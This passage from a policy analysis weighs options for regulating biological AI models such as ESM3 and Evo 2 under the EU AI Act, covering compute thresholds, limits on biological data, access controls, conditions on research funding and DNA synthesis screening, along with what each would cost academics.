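Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the compute thresholds by delegated act, so it might be able to set a lower one on its own for models trained on biological sequences. But the new threshold would still apply only to general-purpose models, so it would cover biological models only if "generality" were read broadly. A threshold that covered every biological model would require an amendment to the Act.

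A threshold of this kind would place little burden on academics, because few universities train models with 10^23 FLOP and a developer can check a model's planned compute before training it. Ordinary models would not soon cross the threshold in large numbers either. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, but Evo 2 40B used less than four times as much as xTrimoPGLM-100B, even though it appeared some 20 months after that model finished training.

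A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be a reasonable way to find the broadest biological models but a poor way to find the most dangerous ones, because training compute is a weak indicator of biological danger. The threshold would have missed the open version of ESM3.

### Controlling data, access or DNA instead

The remaining proposals leave the definition of a general-purpose model alone and control something else that a misuser needs.

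One option is to regulate biological data. The US order told agencies to review the security of their biological data, particularly data on pathogens. A rule about data could be fairly narrow. Only about 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, are viral, and known pathogens are a subset of those. GovAI notes that predicting rare or new protein functions, an especially worrying capability, takes labelled data that are slow and expensive to produce. Restricting new data of this kind would affect future models but not most biologists. However, it would not affect existing models such as ESM3 or Evo 2, and vaccine researchers are among those who most need the restricted data.

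The five organisations also want countries to coordinate on who may use highly sophisticated design tools. EvolutionaryScale already offered the medium and large versions of ESM3 only through an online service with safety filters, so such a rule would make an existing practice mandatory. It would be a much bigger change for developers like the Arc Institute, which publish their weights because other scientists expect to check and build on their work. Governments also couldn't use the rule to recall a model that is already public.

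Funding conditions would reach academics more directly, because universities that want grants have a strong reason to comply. The same briefing proposes tying EU research money to biosecurity standards, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act* suggests requiring early threat modelling and access controls in EU funding and licensing. But most leading developers don't depend on EU grants. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found only one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the top 20 developers of biological AI, and both ESM3 and Evo 2 are American.

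DNA screening has the widest support, including from GovAI, the five organisations and the Commission in its Biotech Act proposal. It applies whether or not the model behind a design is general-purpose, and it also works against people who use no AI. It is currently voluntary in the EU. Many suppliers belong to an international consortium with common standards, but some don't, and a misuser can look for one of those.

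DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden of screening. Academic model developers would be affected only if they also ordered DNA, in which case some orders would involve extra questions and delays. Screening would therefore burden universities far less than the other possible fixes.

The main weakness of screening DNA orders is that AI-designed sequences may not resemble known threats, so GovAI says screening would have to improve along with the tools. Screening also wouldn't catch someone who used the small distilled model to make a toxic chemical or break into a network, because neither involves ordering DNA.
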